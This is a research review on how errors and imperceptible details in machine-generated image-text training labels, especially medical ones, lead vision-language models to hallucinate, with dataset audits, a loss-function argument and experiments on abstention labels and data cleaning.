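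Accuracy scores for the food data reveal little about whether the answers match the images. Rules that copy the recipe into the answer scored 98.7 because the annotators judged whether a response was correct "based on the context", so an ingredient that nobody could see in the photograph could count as correct. Both food datasets averaged below 25 on the scale for use of the image, where 25 (2 out of 5 before rescaling) describes a question that people can answer without looking at the picture.

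Similarly, GPT-4V beat text-only GPT-4 by only about 3 points on accuracy but by about 23 points on use of the image. The comparison is rough because the two models worked from different captions, but it suggests that access to the image changed what the questions were about more than it changed how correct the answers were.

Chen and colleagues asked three medical experts to review descriptions of the kind used in PubMedVision. The experts rated 360 descriptions, four for each of 90 images, on accuracy, relevance, completeness and usefulness. The four descriptions came from the methods compared earlier on the haemorrhage scan:

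- The original captions and article text scored high for accuracy but low for relevance and completeness.
- GPT-4's rewritten versions were more relevant but still incomplete.
- GPT-4V's descriptions from the image alone were relevant and complete, but less accurate and less useful.
- GPT-4V's descriptions from image and text were the most complete and useful, and they also did well on accuracy and relevance.

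The relevance scale comes closest to measuring unsupported detail, because irrelevant content lowers a description's score. But the experts scored each description from 1 to 5 and did not count its errors, so a long description with one false sentence could still score well.

The experts also rated only the descriptions, not the questions and answers that make up the other half of PubMedVision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may have introduced errors, and restrict the dataset to research use.

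### Satellite captions and repeated prompts

Anderson and colleagues could check the satellite captions in fMoW-mm without human judges because their false discovery rate is the share of names in a caption that are missing from the map. Combining GPT-4o's answers to several prompts hardly changed this rate.

The researchers tried one, three and five prompts, and used three for the final dataset because that gave the lowest rate. They suspected that repeated inventions were the cause but did not test this separately. A small made-up example shows how this would work.

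Suppose the map shows Harbour Bridge and Mill Park, and GPT-4o misreads a blurred label as "St Anne's Hospital". The first answer contains all three names, the second contains the bridge and the hospital, and the third contains the park and the hospital. A rule that keeps every name found in at least two answers keeps all three. The false discovery rate is 1 − 2/3, or 33%, the same as for the first answer alone. The invented hospital has the most support, because it appears in all three answers. If each answer had invented a different name, the rule would have removed all the invented names and the rate would be zero.

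Voting therefore removes errors that vary from one answer to the next. Rewording the prompt leaves the model and the blurred label unchanged, so errors they cause can remain. Using several models, as Yu and colleagues did, should help more, but the models may share weaknesses. Two of their three, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, reuse visual components from the third, BLIP-2.

### Audits by medical specialists

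Specialists have reported very low error rates when they compared labels with the source text. For *RadPhi-3* (Ranjit, Srivastav and Ganu, 2024), a radiologist checked questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from 82 articles in Radiopaedia, an online reference work, and found no facts in them that were not in the articles. The data contain no images, so the result shows only that GPT-4 can restate a text faithfully. A label that repeats "complete resorption" of a haemorrhage from a caption would pass the same test, even though the scan cannot show resorption.

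The most favourable audit for chest X-rays is in *CliQ-RRG* (2026), which presents a method for generating radiology reports as questions and answers. Experts reviewed 500 machine-written question-and-answer pairs based on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports. They considered 33 pairs less than fully acceptable, 21 of them only because of minor wording problems. Six pairs left out a finding, two (0.4% of the sample) contained a hallucinated finding, one named the wrong side of the body and one gave the wrong severity. Counting the last four pairs as false labels gives a rate of 0.8%.

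The experts agreed well (Fleiss' kappa 0.77). However, almost half of the pairs concerned a single, unambiguous finding, and only 16% involved several findings or a rare condition. The error rate could be higher in a dataset with more difficult cases.

Pathologists found many more problems in questions about whole microscope slides. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes their review of multiple-choice questions from three public collections, including questions from the training splits. For each question, the pathologists first judged whether the text alone gave away the answer, and only then opened the slide. The researchers weighted the results by how common each type of question was:

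| Criterion | Estimated share of questions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The marked answer is medically correct | 85.6% | 76.9–93.8% |
| Answering requires the slide | 82.3% | 63.3–95.5% |
| The question is worth keeping | 79.5% | 60.2–92.8% |

In the remaining 14.4%, the marked answer was wrong or impossible to judge. The main weaknesses were in questions about cancer stage, molecular subtype and treatment, where answers are unsupported because they depend on clinical information that the tissue does not show. Such questions make up only a small part of the collections, but even for questions about visible structures and diagnosis, only 88.4% of the marked answers were correct. The wide intervals suggest that the sample was small.

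The audit in *MedLVR* (2026) also distinguished between whether a statement is true and whether the image shows it. Experts checked whether a marked region of the image supported the question, and whether answering required looking at that region. Two faults were especially common: some questions contained facts from a medical database that did not apply to the image, and others could be answered from general knowledge or from the diagnosis in the text.

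Counting false and unsupported statements separately can change how a dataset is judged. *On the Importance of Text Preprocessing for Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) gives separate counts for two finished models. A pathologist found similar numbers of factual errors in their reports, but one model made an average of 3.0 statements per report that could not be verified from the slides, and the other made none.

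There is little evidence on generators newer than GPT-4o. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 900 questions about images from a pathology teaching atlas, and pathologists kept 600. The pathologists removed ambiguous questions and answers that the image did not sufficiently support, but they also dropped questions to balance the topics, so the share they dropped is not an error rate. They also added missing context to some of the questions they kept. The questions were for testing models, a purpose for which developers can accept discarding a third of the material and editing the rest by hand.

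*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) reports a failure rate for a recent model, but on a text-only task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered radiology reports to introduce either a clinically significant error or a harmless variation. A clinician reviewed 400 of the 4,000 altered reports and flagged 28 (7%). In some of these, the supposed error changed nothing important, and in others the severity label was wrong. Neither study measures how often a current model misreads a scan when it writes training labels.

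### How reliable the reviewers are

An audit that checks only final answers can miss errors. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, had nine physicians examine GPT-4V's explanations for 207 questions from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V chose the correct option for 81.6% of the questions, but its explanation was flawed in 35.5% of these correct cases, most often in the description of the image. Instruction data often include such explanations, and the student model is trained on their full text.

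The number of flaws found also depended on the physician. When a second physician rated the descriptions for 34 of the questions, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 (a measure like Fleiss' kappa, but for two raters). Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Nine specialties is a small sample, and some may have harder images, but a low error count can mean that the reviewer overlooked errors.

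Models cost less than human reviewers, but they may flag the wrong items. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician checked 60 text-only examples from a medical training set and found factual errors in six. Two models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, each caught three of the six. Their kappa values against the clinician, 0.23 and 0.29, imply that they also flagged about nine and seven items, respectively, that the clinician had accepted. Gemini's flags would therefore put the error rate at about 20% instead of 10%. These figures are rough because there were only six errors, but they are a reason for caution about HalluciDoctor's 32.6%, which rests entirely on the judgement of older models.

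Many audits by specialists are too small to give precise estimates. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) describes a training set of about 13,000 questions that an automatic verifier had approved. Five imaging experts reviewed 15 of these questions and found 14 acceptable. They rejected the other because its MRI scan had too little contrast to evaluate. The acceptance rate was therefore 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 99%.

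Reviewers may also underestimate how much a model can guess from the wording. The pathologists who reviewed the slide questions judged that about 90% of them could not be answered from the text alone. Yet a language model without access to the slides answered about 41% of the larger collection correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. It could draw on general medical knowledge, such as which finding is most common in a given cancer. A correct label can therefore still teach a student model to answer without using the image.

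Two datasets with the same error rate can affect a trained model differently. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out, but if the generator makes the same mistake about every similar image, the student model learns a false rule. Only training a model on the data can show how much harm the false labels do, even when the count of them is exact.

None of these audits could detect unperceived details, because those depend on what the student model can perceive. The pathologists, for example, could open each slide in a viewer, but the model that the same researchers trained receives only 512 numbers for each small tile of the slide, from an encoder that stays frozen during training. A pathologist can confirm a label that mentions a few abnormal cell nuclei, but those numbers may not contain enough information to distinguish the tile from a normal one.

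## Why training on details a model cannot see teaches it to assert them

Even when every label is true, training can teach a student model to invent details if the labels describe things it cannot make out. This follows from the loss function. Researchers have tested the argument mainly on text models, where the student lacks a fact rather than being unable to see a detail.

### The argument step by step

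A radiologist can see differences between images that a student model cannot detect. Suppose one chest X-ray shows the fine line of a small pneumothorax and another, otherwise identical, does not. If the encoder loses the line, the language model receives the same vectors for both. Let z be all the information the student can extract from an image. When two images have the same z and come with the same question, the student must assign the same probabilities to the possible answers.

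The loss is lowest when those probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. Take all the training examples that share one z and one question. Let p(y) be the share of them with the label y, and P(y) the probability the student assigns to y. Their average loss, counted per whole answer, is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log P(y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P)$$

The entropy H(p) measures how much the labels vary and does not depend on the student. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities P are from the label frequencies p. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, so training pushes P towards p.

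If a detail leaves no trace in z, matching the frequencies amounts to guessing. The X-rays with and without the fine line fall into the same group. If 10% of the labels in that group mention a pneumothorax, the student does best by giving "pneumothorax" a probability of 10% on every film. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

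$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here D_unf is the set of training examples that lie outside the model's knowledge, and s_i is the label of example i. The guess is the same distribution of answers for every question in D_unf. In ordinary fine-tuning, this distribution equals the label frequencies in D_unf.

The student also learns how to word its guesses from the labels. If some labels are "the image does not settle the question", the student gives that answer a proportionate probability. If none are, the loss is lowest when hedged answers have zero probability, so the student states its guesses as flatly as it states details it can see.

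Real training only approaches this minimum. A student can also lower its training loss by memorising the labels of individual images, but this does not help with new images.

### A worked example: lesion size without a scale bar

Suppose a developer trains a student on scans that have no scale bar and vary in magnification. The captions come from patient records and are all correct. They give the lesion size as 2 cm in 30% of cases, 3 cm in 45% and 4 cm in 25%. Nothing in the images is related to the size. The size is an unsupported detail, because a radiologist could not read it from the scan either. An unperceived detail has the same effect on the student, because z lacks the information in both cases.

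The student learns the probabilities 30%, 45% and 25%. If it always gives the most probable answer, it outputs "3 cm" for every scan and is wrong 55% of the time. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right in 0.30² + 0.45² + 0.25² = 35.5% of cases and wrong in 64.5%. Training on more scans of the same kind would change neither figure.

Now suppose the developer replaces some captions, chosen at random, with "The size cannot be judged from this image."

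| | No such labels | 20% of labels | 40% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "2 cm" | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| Probability of "3 cm" | 45% | 36% | 27% |
| Probability of "4 cm" | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Probability of "cannot be judged" | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Most probable answer | "3 cm" | "3 cm" | "cannot be judged" |
| Scans given a wrong size | 55% | 55% | 0% |

If 20% of the labels are abstentions, a student that gives its most probable answer still says "3 cm". It switches abruptly to abstaining once abstentions outnumber the "3 cm" labels, at about 31% of all labels. The threshold can be higher because a model writes one token at a time. If every size label begins with "The lesion measures", the student first chooses between that opening and the abstention. The three sizes then count together, so abstentions must make up more than half of the labels before the student abstains.

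It also matters which scans receive the abstention labels. If half of the scans had a readable scale bar, the developer could keep the sizes for those and use the abstention for the rest. The bar is visible, so the student could learn when to give a size. If the developer spread the abstentions at random over all the scans, a student that samples its answers would abstain equally often with and without a bar.

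### Accurate probabilities, overconfident sentences

In the first version of the example, the student's internal probabilities are accurate. It gives "3 cm" a probability of 45%, and 45% of the lesions measure 3 cm. Training discourages excess certainty in these probabilities. The average loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.07 when they match the true frequencies, and it would rise to 2.54 if the student gave "3 cm" a probability of 98% and the other sizes 1% each.

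A reader of the sentence "The lesion measures 3 cm" cannot tell whether the student gave it a probability of 45% or 99%. The wording can therefore be overconfident even when the student's probabilities are accurate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues more generally that, even under ideal conditions, a language model with accurate probabilities can be expected to produce some false statements. A developer with access to the probabilities could flag uncertain answers, although in a long report a low probability may only mean that there were several ways to phrase the same finding.

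Common scoring rules make the problem worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test awards one point for a correct size and nothing otherwise, a student that always says "3 cm" averages 0.45 points, while one that always abstains gets none. The second version of Radiology's Last Exam deducts as many points for a confident error as it awards for a confident correct answer. Under that rule, the same guess averages −0.10 points, so abstaining is better.

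This happens whether or not the labels are true. If the captions gave false sizes in the same proportions, the student would learn the same thing. A false label about something visible can do less harm than a true one about something invisible. If a random 10% of the labels named the wrong side of the chest, the correct side would still be the most probable answer on every film.

Machine-made questions add to the effect because they nearly always have an answer. A generator that works from a caption writes the question and answer together, so it is unlikely to produce questions about details the caption leaves out. A model trained only on such pairs gets no examples in which declining to answer is correct.

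Models already abstain too rarely after general instruction tuning. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three open VLMs on questions that nobody could answer from the image. Without further instructions, InternVL3-8B declined to answer only 26.6% of them. Adding an instruction before the question to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence raised that rate by 38.9 percentage points, so the model evidently could still abstain after training.

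A refusal does not prove that the model detected what was missing. In the same experiment, a vague instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered" raised the refusal rate by 30.9 points. In a smaller version of the model, this instruction worked better than the one about evidence.

Many questions cannot be answered from an image because the relevant detail is too small. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) used a model to sort such unanswerable questions by why the image did not settle them. The relevant part of the image was too small or too coarse in 52% of cases, and the object was missing altogether in only 9.5%. A person writing abstention examples by hand would probably think of the missing object first.

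### New facts and lost accuracy in text models

The best-known experiment on the subject used only text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". Before fine-tuning, they tested which answers the model already knew. They put each question to the model with ten prompts, and for each prompt took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classified the fact as unknown.

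They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the model on other facts. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned all of them, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen.

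The fall was close to linear. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where N counts the training examples of each type that the model has learned and |D| is the size of the training set. For a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, learning all the unknown ones should cost about four points. The measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. In the extreme case, a training set made up only of unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the model had known well before training dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 rounds. The damage also reached kinds of questions that the training data did not contain.

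Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the labels of the unknown examples with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Training past that point no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model had learned to abstain on some questions it could have answered.

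### Direct tests of the blind guess

Kang and colleagues directly tested whether a model had learned to guess, which a fall in accuracy does not show. Using Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, they changed only the labels of the unfamiliar training examples and observed the model's answers to unfamiliar questions.

One of their experiments used multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In another, this was true only of the familiar examples, and the unfamiliar ones were labelled half B and half C. The models trained on these sets both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split between the four letters and the second model's approached half B and half C, as the formula for the blind guess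 predicts.

A second experiment, with short trivia questions, compared three ways of labelling:

- With the correct answer on every example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels spread at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

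The third result matches the case of the student given abstentions scattered over scans with and without a scale bar. For refusals to work, they have to be on the examples that the particular model cannot answer, and finding those requires testing the model first.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. Under the second rule, saying "3 cm" for every lesion would average −0.75 points, compared with 0 for abstaining. Xu and Lian deducted only 0.025 points for a forbidden term in an answer about a wafer map, which is unlikely to discourage guessing.

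Long answers are harder to correct, because "I don't know" is the wrong label for a paragraph that is mostly right. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to score the facts in biographies and film plots, and designed it not to give high scores to claims it could not judge. With ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the facts in biographies and 45% of those in plots were true. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised the shares to 64% and 80%. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the ordinary fine-tuned model named a town and both main characters, while the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. The equivalent in radiology would be a report that mentions a lesion but leaves out its size.

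### Why new facts damage old ones, and self-distillation as a remedy

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people so that they could control what a model knew. Each person had a year of birth, a year of death, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the details of 2,000 of these people and withheld the details of the other 1,000. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions about these people.

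When all the training questions of one type, such as what a person studied, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people the model knew. Including a few known people made the drop considerably smaller. Even a small number of questions seriously reduced accuracy if they all concerned unknown people. The closest parallel in image data would be a type of question that the student model can never answer from what it sees, such as lesion size in a dataset with no scale bars.

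Dang and colleagues also examined the model's internal workings and found that, after training on unknown people, it gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words when answering. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks worded like the faulty one and by about 6 points on tasks worded differently, whether or not the meaning was the same. This could matter for machine-made questions, since generators tend to repeat their phrasing.

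Their remedy was to place known examples at the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data helped less.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues offer a different explanation and a stronger remedy in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then measured accuracy on other facts the models already knew before training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

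The remedy is self-distillation. The researchers trained the model on the known facts for one round and kept a frozen copy as a teacher. They then continued training on all the facts with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labels. The second is a KL divergence that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's, and λ sets its weight. With the KL term added, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the method also reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

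To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model to say which countries invented places were in. Some places had names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real names, and others had random codes. With a million invented places, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names resembled real ones and by at most 4 when they were random codes. If answering questions beyond its knowledge had simply taught the model to make things up, both sets should have done similar damage. They conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

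This finding suggests that the fall in accuracy Gekhman and colleagues measured is probably due largely to forgetting, so it is little evidence of whether a model learns to guess, although it is commonly read that way. The finding does not weaken the results of Kang and colleagues, because their experiments concern questions that the model could not answer in the first place.

Self-distillation can keep a model from inventing visual details only if the base model, which acts as the teacher, is already cautious about them. In a simplified version of the loss with λ = 1, the student's best probabilities are the average of the label frequencies and the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher abstains on every scan without a scale bar, the student assigns 50% to abstaining, 15% to "2 cm", 22.5% to "3 cm" and 12.5% to "4 cm", so its most probable answer is to abstain. If the teacher already states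 sizes, the student will keep stating them.

### From missing facts to invisible details

A text model can eventually learn an unknown fact because the question contains a name it can associate with the answer. If a student model receives no trace of a fine line in an image, it can learn the label only by memorising which training image it belongs to. The student should therefore be more strictly limited to blind guessing about invisible details than a text model is about missing facts.

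Radiology is the clearest case, because radiologists often compare an X-ray in their reports with an earlier one that the model never receives. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) found that generated reports refer to invented earlier examinations because the models were trained on this kind of text.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in RadTex, a small model trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. RadTex referred to an earlier examination it had never been given in 43.0% of the reports it generated. When the researchers deleted every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model, these invented references fell by 99.8%, to about one report in a thousand.

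Deleting the sentences also lowered the model's score for clinical findings in its reports by 4.0%, perhaps because some of them also described things visible on the X-ray. Rewriting them to keep the finding and drop the comparison might avoid this. The experiment supports the argument well, since true labels written by people produced the invented statements and removing those labels stopped them. But references to an earlier X-ray use stock phrases that are easy to filter out, while details that a radiologist can see and the student cannot have no such standard wording. Two later methods address other parts of the problem. KnowAda adapts captions to the details the student can see, and VHM, a remote-sensing model, is also trained on questions that do not fit the image.

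Abstention labels also work in VLMs, with a similar drawback to the one in text models. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B each question about a photograph ten times and counted the question as known if at least seven answers were correct. They then trained the model to answer the known questions and say "I don't know" to the others.

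Of the test questions, 40% were unknown to the model. Correct refusals rose from 1.8% to 32.7% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 45.8% to 34.4%. Training that contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one kept correct answers at 45.9% but raised correct refusals to only 14.1%. The photographs were clear and the questions required background knowledge, so the experiment mainly concerns facts the model lacks about what an image shows.

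### When training teaches a student to see

The argument applies only if the detail is missing from z, and the encoder alone does not determine z. The encoder may pass on information that the language model has not yet learned to use. The student can then lower its loss further by using that information than by guessing, so the same labels can teach it to recognise the detail.

When VLMs answer questions about everyday photographs wrongly, their internal vectors often seem to contain evidence of the right answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two VLMs about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a small classifier to check whether the model's internal vectors contained evidence of both the object and the correct property. The vectors contained evidence of both in an estimated 84.4%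 of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Allowing for classifier mistakes, the cautious lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%.

Making the models give more weight to the part of the image with the object corrected 25.2% of the errors with detectable evidence and 12% of the others. This suggests that the distinction is real, although most errors remained. As the researchers covered the object with more noise, the share of LLaVA's errors with detectable evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. The high shares may not hold for medical images, because the colour of a traffic light is much easier to detect than a thin line on an X-ray reduced to 224 pixels.

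Other work on ordinary photographs also suggests that weak image encoders are not the main problem. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that VLMs receive the information they need to classify objects but can use it only after enough suitable training. After training on classification data, they matched the best specialised classifiers. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) casts doubt on weak encoders as the main reason why models mention absent objects.

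Developers can supply the information a model lacks for measuring lesions. In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) gave models a medical image and the physical size of a pixel, which serves the same purpose as a scale bar. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 121,000 examples, including 5,500 on the size of a tumour or other lesion. The labels came from outlines of the lesions, and each training answer located the ends of the lesion before calculating its length.

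After training, the average error was 26.0% of the true size. Without this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average error of 7,680.9%, so some of its estimates must have been far too large. The best untrained model was Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, whose average error was 72.6%.

Checking whether a model's answers vary with the true size is a better test of measurement than average error alone. In the worked example, a student model that outputs 3 cm for every lesion has an average error of only 21%, because the sizes differ so little. Yao and colleagues converted the trained model's size estimates for kidney tumours into cancer stages and compared these with the stages implied by the true sizes, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.726. A model that gave the same size every time would score zero, so this one had learned to measure, at least roughly. It had the most trouble finding the ends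 of the lesion, and small lesions remained difficult.

Developers can run a similar check on any detail in their labels by measuring the student's loss on new images. In the worked example, no student that ignores the image can get below 1.07 on average. A lower loss means the student is using something in the scans related to size, though possibly an indirect clue, such as the look of scans from a hospital that treats larger tumours.

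Partial information makes the student's guesses more accurate, but the student still states them without qualification unless some of the training labels express doubt. Suppose it can detect that a lesion has a ragged edge, and lesions with ragged edges measure 2 cm in 10% of cases, 3 cm in 30% and 4 cm in 60%. It will answer "4 cm" for all of them and be wrong 40% of the time, whereas "3 cm" would be wrong 70% of the time.

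## Experiments that change the training text and measure hallucination

Quigley and colleagues deleted references to earlier X-rays from radiology reports and retrained their model, which then produced fewer invented references. Because they had changed only the training text, they could attribute the drop to the deletion. Other researchers have changed the training text for everyday photographs and satellite images, either by removing doubtful statements from the labels or by adding questions about things that are not in the image.

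### Removing details the student cannot answer

KnowAda, short for "Knowledge Adapted", is a method for fitting captions to a particular student. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, applied it to DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long captions written by people. The method has three steps:

1. Gemini writes questions that the caption answers, usually about 13 per caption.
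2. The student answers each question ten times from the image, and Gemini compares its answers with the caption.
3. Gemini rewrites the caption, deleting or generalising the details behind the questions that the student got wrong too often.

Each question i receives a difficulty score, the share of wrong answers:

$$df_i = \frac{|I_i|}{|C_i| + |I_i|}$$

I_i is the set of incorrect answers and C_i the set of correct ones, so the score is the share of answers that are incorrect. A question counts as unknown if its score is above a threshold T. One photograph shows a monorail in Las Vegas with three limousines parked under the track. The student identified the monorail in six of ten attempts and the number of limousines in four, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.6. With T at 0.5, only the number counts as unknown of these two. The student also failed to identify the type of car, and Gemini changed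 "three limousines" to "vehicles".

A lower threshold removes more detail. At 20%, the setting in the main comparison, three wrong answers out of ten are enough for a question to count as unknown. At 100%, the caption does not change. The paper's example for a threshold of 70% contradicts this rule, because it lists both questions as unknown although both scores are below 0.7.

Yanuka and colleagues fine-tuned three small student models on the original and the adapted captions of the same photographs. They split the models' descriptions of new photographs into single statements, and three people compared each statement with the image. The table shows the results before and after adaptation. Coverage is the number of confirmed statements divided by the number of statements in a reference description.

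| Student | Captions written by | Contradicted statements | Coverage | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | People | 33.4% → 17.1% | 48.1% → 31.8% | 109 → 55 |
| LLaVA-7B | Gemini | 19.3% → 15.8% | 65.3% → 47.4% | 79 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA | People | 51.8% → 34.5% | 31.4% → 22.5% | 100 → 53 |
| TinyLLaVA | Gemini | 52.1% → 34.0% | 40.8% → 40.9% | 71 → 51 |
| PaliGemma | People | 20.4% → 18.3% | 43.2% → 38.9% | 62 → 65 |
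| PaliGemma | Gemini | 19.0% → 18.4% | 67.8% → 61.2% | 72 → 54 |

For LLaVA-7B trained on human captions, the share of contradicted statements halved, but coverage fell by a third. PaliGemma hardly changed. The raters judged only 20 images per student, with about 175 statements, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

The paper's formulas for "contradiction precision" and "contradiction recall" appear to be swapped. The precision formula divides the number of contradicted statements by the number of statements in the reference description, and the recall formula divides it by the number in the student's caption. But the paper describes precision, which is the measure in the table, as the likelihood that a statement in the student's caption is false, and the results fit this description. In 11 of the 12 sets of human ratings, the contradicted and confirmed shares add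 up to 100%, as in 33.4% and 66.6%, so the 33.4% is the share of the student's statements that the image contradicts. In the twelfth set, TinyLLaVA on the original human captions, both shares are 51.8%, so at least one must be wrong.

### When accurate captions produce more errors

Yanuka and colleagues consider the human captions more detailed and more reliable than Gemini's. Yet 33.4% of LLaVA-7B's statements were contradicted after training on the human captions, compared with 19.3% after training on Gemini's. An audit that counted only false labels would have rated the human captions higher, even though they led to more hallucination. So replacing machine-made labels with accurate human ones doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination in the model trained on them.

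This fits the argument that a student learns to guess at details it cannot see, but only weakly supports it. The other two students made about the same share of errors with either type of caption. The human captions were also longer, averaging 122 words against 92, and LLaVA-7B learned to write longer descriptions from them. Contradictions became more common towards the end of all the students' descriptions, so length could account for part of the gap.

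The number of unknown questions is also inconclusive. LLaVA-7B failed an average of 6.3 questions per human caption and 5.2 per Gemini caption, but per 100 words it failed 5.2 and 5.7 respectively. The human captions therefore contained more details beyond the student's ability, but not more per word.

Only about half of the unknown questions were common to all three students, so a developer has to repeat the test for every new student. With 13 questions and ten attempts at each, the test takes about 130 answers per image.

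KnowAda tests the student before training, so in domain adaptation it would also delete details that the student could have learned to recognise, such as those of a chest X-ray. A developer would need to find out which failures persist after some training on the field's images.

### Removing false statements

Yu and colleagues estimated the hallucination rate of LLaVA's instruction data at 32.6%. They then cleaned the data with HalluciDoctor, a consistency filter that removes statements that three VLMs do not confirm from the image.

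ChatGPT makes the deletions and is not allowed to replace what it removes. For example, the original description of a girl reading on the floor places two chairs in different parts of the room and mentions a bird near the top of the scene. The cleaned version keeps the chairs but drops their positions and the bird. On average, cleaning shortened the text from 96 to 88 words.

Yu and colleagues then trained two open models from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, on the original and the cleaned data. They asked both models to describe 500 new photographs in detail and counted the sentences with each type of error.

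| Student | Error | After original data | After cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Object | 35.0% | 19.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Relation | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Attribute | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Object | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Relation | 32.0% | 21.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Attribute | 29.1% | 24.2% |

All the error rates fell, which is good evidence that faulty labels cause some of a student's hallucinations. The size of the effect is less certain because the cleaning and the evaluation both relied partly on BLIP-2. Yu and colleagues used it to help choose which training statements to delete, and they also added its output, along with that of other models, to the human annotations of the test images. A student that had learned to describe images as BLIP-2 does would have an advantage in this evaluation.

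The POPE result is more independent. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.1% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 63.2% to 68.5% when they were chosen adversarially.

MiniGPT-4 was also one of the three VLMs that checked the labels, so the filter may have removed some true statements because this model could not detect what they described, much as KnowAda does. mPLUG-Owl was not used in the cleaning, and its object errors fell by 10 points, compared with 15 for MiniGPT-4. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't separate the effect of removing false statements from the effect of removing true ones that MiniGPT-4 could not detect.

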